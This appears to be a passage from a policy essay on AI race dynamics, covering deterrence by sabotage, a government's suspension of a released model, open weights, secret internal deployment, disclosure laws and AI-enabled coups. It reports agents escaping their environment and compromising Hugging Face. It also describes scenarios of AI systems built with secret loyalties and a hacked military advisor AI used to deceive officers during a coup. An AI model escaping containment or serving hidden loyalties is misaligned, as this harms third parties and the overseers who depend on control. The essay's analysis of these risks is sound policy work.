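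Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Governments can also clarify their limits through talks, or through mild sabotage that warns of worse to come. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.

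Their cyberattack example supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. A vague threat may well have discouraged a catastrophic attack, but smaller intrusions into American networks are common. Similarly, in Altman's record of land grabs, states that can deter an invasion still lose territory at their edges. If the danger in AI comes from many small steps, deterring only the largest might not be enough.

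Even a clear red line is of little use if nobody can see a rival cross it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could mistake a project to expand cloud computing for a bid for superintelligence, or miss a real bid. Spying on a rival's progress could make matters worse, because the same intelligence would help a state copy the rival's work.

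Abecassis worries that automated research could move too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, automated research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave ample time for sabotage. These are forecasts, since no AI company is known to have fully automated its research. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that if progress is very fast, China may not notice until too late, and if it is slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate.

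Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined state. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. A delay is worth much less than *x* unless the defender can use the time to catch up or negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would still be useful, because the threat of it would push a state towards less alarming methods and force it to spend money on protection.

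The saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might dismiss its threats of sabotage as a bluff.

Delaney estimates how likely each step of the argument is. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are personal judgements, but a chain of events can be unlikely overall even when each step is more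 likely than not.

### How much would the leader gain?

The case for sabotage depends on superintelligence making its owner nearly unbeatable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game theory paper, models this by assuming that the loser of the race cannot strike back. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the up-front cost of acting. The more destructive the retaliation, the larger the prize must be. In the model's AGI race, *D* drops out because a state that holds back does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe doesn't deter any state.

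James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, rejects that assumption in his chapter of the RAND collection. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If the state built a near-perfect missile defence, the enemy would turn to decoys, unpredictable flight paths and other means of delivery. Fearon thinks the state is unlikely to succeed either way unless it has something like mind control.

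He cites North Korea as evidence that wealth and technology do not overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads, yet it can neither safely invade the country nor make it disarm. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

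Fearon does think AGI could help a state seize marginal territory. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could then matter less as a fait accompli itself than as a way to make territorial ones easier.

CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A state would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be impractical. Fearon similarly points out that turning a good idea for a weapon into a working military force takes factories, training and thousands of small decisions. Rivals could use the delay to copy the technology or prepare a defence. Their chance of success, *p*, might therefore fall more slowly than the speed of AI progress would suggest.

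But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than what it can really do. If Chinese leaders thought an American system would soon leave them defenceless, they might attack even if Fearon was right. Mueller compares this to Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led the country into a disastrous war.

Chinese leaders might also see no reason to attack. Mueller suggests that they could let American companies make the breakthroughs, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case they would want the American projects to continue. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the overriding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

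### Alternatives to threats

A country can also try to make falling behind less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down. In the arithmetic above, their strategy would reduce *x*, the loss from a rival's lead, and so reduce the temptation to strike early. It could also make American projects harder to sabotage, which conflicts with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable. They warn that heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

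Patell and Guest consider how the leading state could reassure its rivals. The United States could promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, and take steps that would make breaking the promise harmful to itself or technically difficult. For instance, it might write respect for national sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems' behavior.

Such a promise faces a more severe form of the commitment problem that Tarar saw in land disputes. A penalty that restrains the United States today might seem trivial once the country had overwhelming power. New leaders could also take office, or the current ones could become more ambitious as dominance got closer. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it.

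Real governments are likely to be less certain, so modest reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack. The defender in the example above attacks when it puts the danger at more than one in three, so it would hold off if American promises lowered its estimate from 40% to 30%.

The promises would also have to cover private companies, because rivals may treat a company's AI as the government's. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

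## Could an AI company present governments with a fait accompli?

An AI company could present governments with a fait accompli, most clearly by publishing a model that anyone can copy. This would be much harder with a model it runs on its own servers, because its government can order it to switch the model off. The United States forced Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to do so in June 2026.

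Altman writes about states, which have no authority above them, so applying his concept to companies is an inference. No court could order Russia out of Crimea, but a company's own government can fine it, seize its data centres or ban its products without going to war. Foreign governments can keep the company's products out of their own markets, but to stop its research they would have to persuade its home government or resort to sabotage, as in the MAIM proposal.

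### Releasing a model to the public

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Claude Fable 5, while a few partners working on cyber defence got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

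The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the law and security site Lawfare, gives both sides of the dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls the flaws minor and says other public models could find them too. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

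The launch was not much of a fait accompli, since Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government beforehand. The refusal that Sacks describes comes closer. If his account is right, Anthropic held on to something it already had and bet that the government would not escalate.

The government let the models return in stages. It approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the outcome largely restored the status quo.

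A government can therefore reverse this kind of release quickly, but not completely. After a model is withdrawn, users still know about the software flaws they found with it, and a rival can still train its own model on answers it has collected, a practice called distillation.

The government's legal position was also uncertain. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and that using a model remotely may not count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that under the existing rules, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Anthropic complied, but another company might have fought the order in court.

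Reversal also becomes harder as more people depend on a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A government would hesitate to switch off a model that its own analysts used every day. This dependence raises *c*, the defender's cost of fighting in the earlier arithmetic, so a company might create a fait accompli simply by becoming hard to do without.

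### Government access before release

Ten days before the ban, Donald Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

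Critics think the ban on Fable made the arrangement mandatory in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

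The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare that October, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Early access removes the element of surprise, which Altman considers one of the main advantages of a fait accompli. But it would do little about a model that a company never released, because the 30 days count back from a release. A model could also be exceptionally good at AI research without being good enough at hacking to qualify. And a company could refuse to take part, although after June it would have good reason to expect retaliation.

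### Publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. When a company publishes them, everyone can see that it has done so, but nobody can reverse it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that even the developer loses control of the model.

Releasing a model publicly is harder to reverse than a land grab, because a government cannot retrieve every copy of a file. It could order websites to delete the model and forbid cloud companies to run it, but copies on private computers and in other countries would remain. Punishing the company would not undo the release, so it would make sense mainly as a warning to others.

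A government that wants to prevent publication therefore has to set its red line in advance, and American law may make this difficult. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that it is unclear whether weights count as speech protected by the US Constitution.

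Washington also has no authority over Chinese developers. According to a Lawfare analysis, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models.

The company also gives up a good deal, because its competitors can use the model as freely as it can. Publishing weights is therefore a poor way to gain dominance, though it is an effective way to end an argument over whether the public should have a model. If the best open models remain months behind the leading closed ones, governments still have some time to prepare by using the stronger models to find and repair software flaws before the open models catch up. Trump's order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs.

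### Using a model in secret

A company can also gain an advantage by developing a model and keeping it for its own use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They expect it to become more common because a model that can do AI research helps its owner build a better one, so a company that is ahead can extend its lead. Competing companies would lose from this, and governments and the public might too if the company gained enough power to ignore them. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent".

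In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it. Nobody outside the companies can easily check this, but there is evidence of a gap. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the model was more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released days earlier.

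Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks company leaders would hide the arrival of AGI from most people but tell the White House. If they didn't tell the president, a whistleblower could alarm him into shutting the project down, whereas a president who already knew might treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress but not from Soviet spies. Congress and the public would then face the fait accompli, while the president, the person best placed to stop the project, would have agreed to it.

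A company might even conceal an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors very rapidly. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, calls this "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". Large projects usually leak because many people know about them, but a few researchers might run this one by directing thousands of AI workers. A company can monitor everything those workers write and erase their memories. Its data centres would look much the same from outside whether they were serving customers or running AI researchers.

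The essay also describes several obstacles to secrecy. The project might cost $10–100 billion, and that much money is easier to raise with an impressive public product. Employees could talk, though people might dismiss their warnings as hype, and foreign intelligence agencies could find out anyway. If the lead stayed secret, it would become a fait accompli only when the company revealed it and left the government to decide whether to dismantle the project.

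Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy as well. News of a breakthrough can attract thieves, and a hostile state that stole a model capable of automating AI research could quickly catch up. Announcements may also push competitors to move faster. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for that reason, but he now thinks competitors are already racing about as fast as they can. He would keep the weights secret but publish what the models can do and let thousands of outside researchers test them.

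Holding a model back can also be a safety measure. Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to selected users. In June it released Fable, which had more safeguards, to the public. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Outsiders who know only that a company is withholding a model can't easily tell whether the company is being careful or building up a lead.

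### Would disclosure rules give enough warning?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first law on frontier AI safety in the United States. It requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before making the model available to third parties (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). Using the model internally does not trigger this requirement.

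Large developers must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or at another reasonable interval the developer chooses (Morrison Foerster, 2025). They are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill digest on Plural Policy.

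If Kokotajlo's guess is right, a quarterly summary could reach the office before the public learned of a new capability. But a very fast burst of research could begin just after one summary and be nearly over by the next. The office would also depend on the company's own assessment of the danger. SB 53 does not give the office the power to halt a project, but it does protect whistleblowers, who might raise the alarm sooner.

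The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes a threshold of computing power, which could give earlier warning than California's summaries. However, the duties mainly concern models placed on the European market, and the act's preamble largely excludes purely internal uses. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to mean more than a public or commercial release. Regulators could therefore argue that the rules cover internal use, but a company could dispute that reading.

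Even a timely warning would help only if a government had the legal power to act on it. The export controls that removed Fable applied to foreigners, so they might not stop a company's American employees from using a model in their own offices. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reporting, greater visibility into internal deployments and a clear government capacity to respond.

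### Seizing power

A company's leaders could also try to take over the government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how one person or a small group might do this with AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but they might replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the coup's leaders. A chief executive could build secret loyalties into AI systems that the army later buys. A few people might also keep the best systems for hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves.

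In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its AI research and then the rest of its workforce, and builds a vast network of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make tiny drones that disable key officials, and declares himself head of state.

This would be brute force against the government, because the chief executive would take everything and disable the people who could stop him. The coup could still be a fait accompli toward the rest of the armed forces, much as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait could be one toward the United States. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other units did not intervene. In another of its scenarios, plotters hack the AI system that advises the military and use it to tell every officer that the coup already has broad support.

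The company's earlier steps would look more like ordinary faits accomplis. Replacing employees with AI, restricting access to the best model and building another factory are all limited moves, and a government might tolerate each one. Forethought recommends that companies share powerful capabilities with several independent groups and that armies buy AI systems from more than one supplier. These measures would have to be in place before AI could help with a coup, while the government could still enforce them.
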